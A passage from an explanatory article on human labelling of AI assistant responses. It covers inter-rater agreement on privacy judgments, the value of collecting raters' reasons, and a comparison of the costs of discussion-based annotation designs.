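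The dataset has 3,516 sets of labels from 599 people, covering 1,350 pairs. Agreement was fairly high, partly because the researchers kept only pairs on which AI judges had mostly agreed.

| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which version is better? | 78.1% | 0.606 |
| Does it leak sensitive information? | 78.4% | 0.558 |
| Does it omit relevant information? | 75.8% | 0.120 |

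Tamber and colleagues attribute the last kappa largely to the rarity of omissions, which raters marked in only 16.5 per cent of responses. But the figures also imply that when one rater reported an omission, a second rater confirmed it only about 27 per cent of the time. Raters saw only the two versions, not the emails and other records the assistant had consulted, so they often couldn't know what was missing. The AI comparison covered the same two versions, so it couldn't supply that information.

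In a neutral comparison of the smacking answers, raters would read that one version mentions a light smack and the other doesn't. This would help raters who skimmed, without pressuring those who think smacking is up to parents. Even this comparison wouldn't be completely neutral, because any list of differences draws attention to what is on it. To measure this effect, a team could ask a random group of raters to check their work without seeing the comparison.

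### Asking for reasons

A label of "acceptable" doesn't show why raters disagreed, but a sentence from the rater often can. "I didn't see the smack" points to a slip, "a smack leaves no injury" to the guidelines, and "that's up to the parents" to a difference in values. In *From Noise to Nuance*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that annotation projects should routinely collect such reasons. They compared 101 papers on subjective labelling against qualitative analysis, a social science method in which researchers interpret texts closely and revise their categories as they read.

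In qualitative work, the people who define the categories usually apply them too, and they stop when new texts no longer suggest new ideas. In most labelling projects, researchers fix the categories in advance, hire others to apply them and stop when the dataset is large enough. Wan and colleagues recommend running pilot tests, paying raters for thoughtful interpretation, letting them add to the labels, asking about their experiences and beliefs, and having them explain their choices. Their position paper offers no experiment to show that this advice produces better labels.

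*PrivacyAlign* gives some evidence that reasons are useful. AI judges became more reliable when they could read people's labels and explanations for other responses to the same prompt. However, the MicroTalk results suggest that having to write a reason may change a rater's answer. A team that asks for reasons in one batch but not the next may mistake that effect for a change in raters' standards.

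### What the designs cost

MicroTalk paid 5 cents for each step, Cicero paid each rater 50 cents for a discussion, and Case Law Grounding paid $15 for a batch of ten cases. These rates reflect very different hourly wages, so time is a better basis for comparison. The table converts time to cost at $15 an hour, the median wage in the union survey of American data workers.

| Design | Time per rater and item | Cost per rater and item |
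| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain label, in the MicroTalk study | 45 seconds | $0.19 |
| MicroTalk | 75 seconds | $0.31 |
| Cicero, discussion only | 225 seconds | $0.94 |
| Two-round discussion by Schaekermann and colleagues | About 6 minutes | $1.50 |
| Case Law Grounding | 3 to 4.5 minutes | $0.75 to $1.13 |

Cicero costs about $1.90 per case because each discussion needs two raters, and the two-round design costs about $4.50 because it normally uses three. A team can save most of this by discussing only disputed items. Three plain labels for each of 1,000 answers cost about $560. If raters split on 200, discussing those in groups of three adds $900, whereas discussing all 1,000 would cost $4,500. Chen and colleagues think that for ordinary training data it may be cheaper to collect more labels and tolerate the noise. They recommend reserving discussion for difficult test questions and high-stakes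 decisions.
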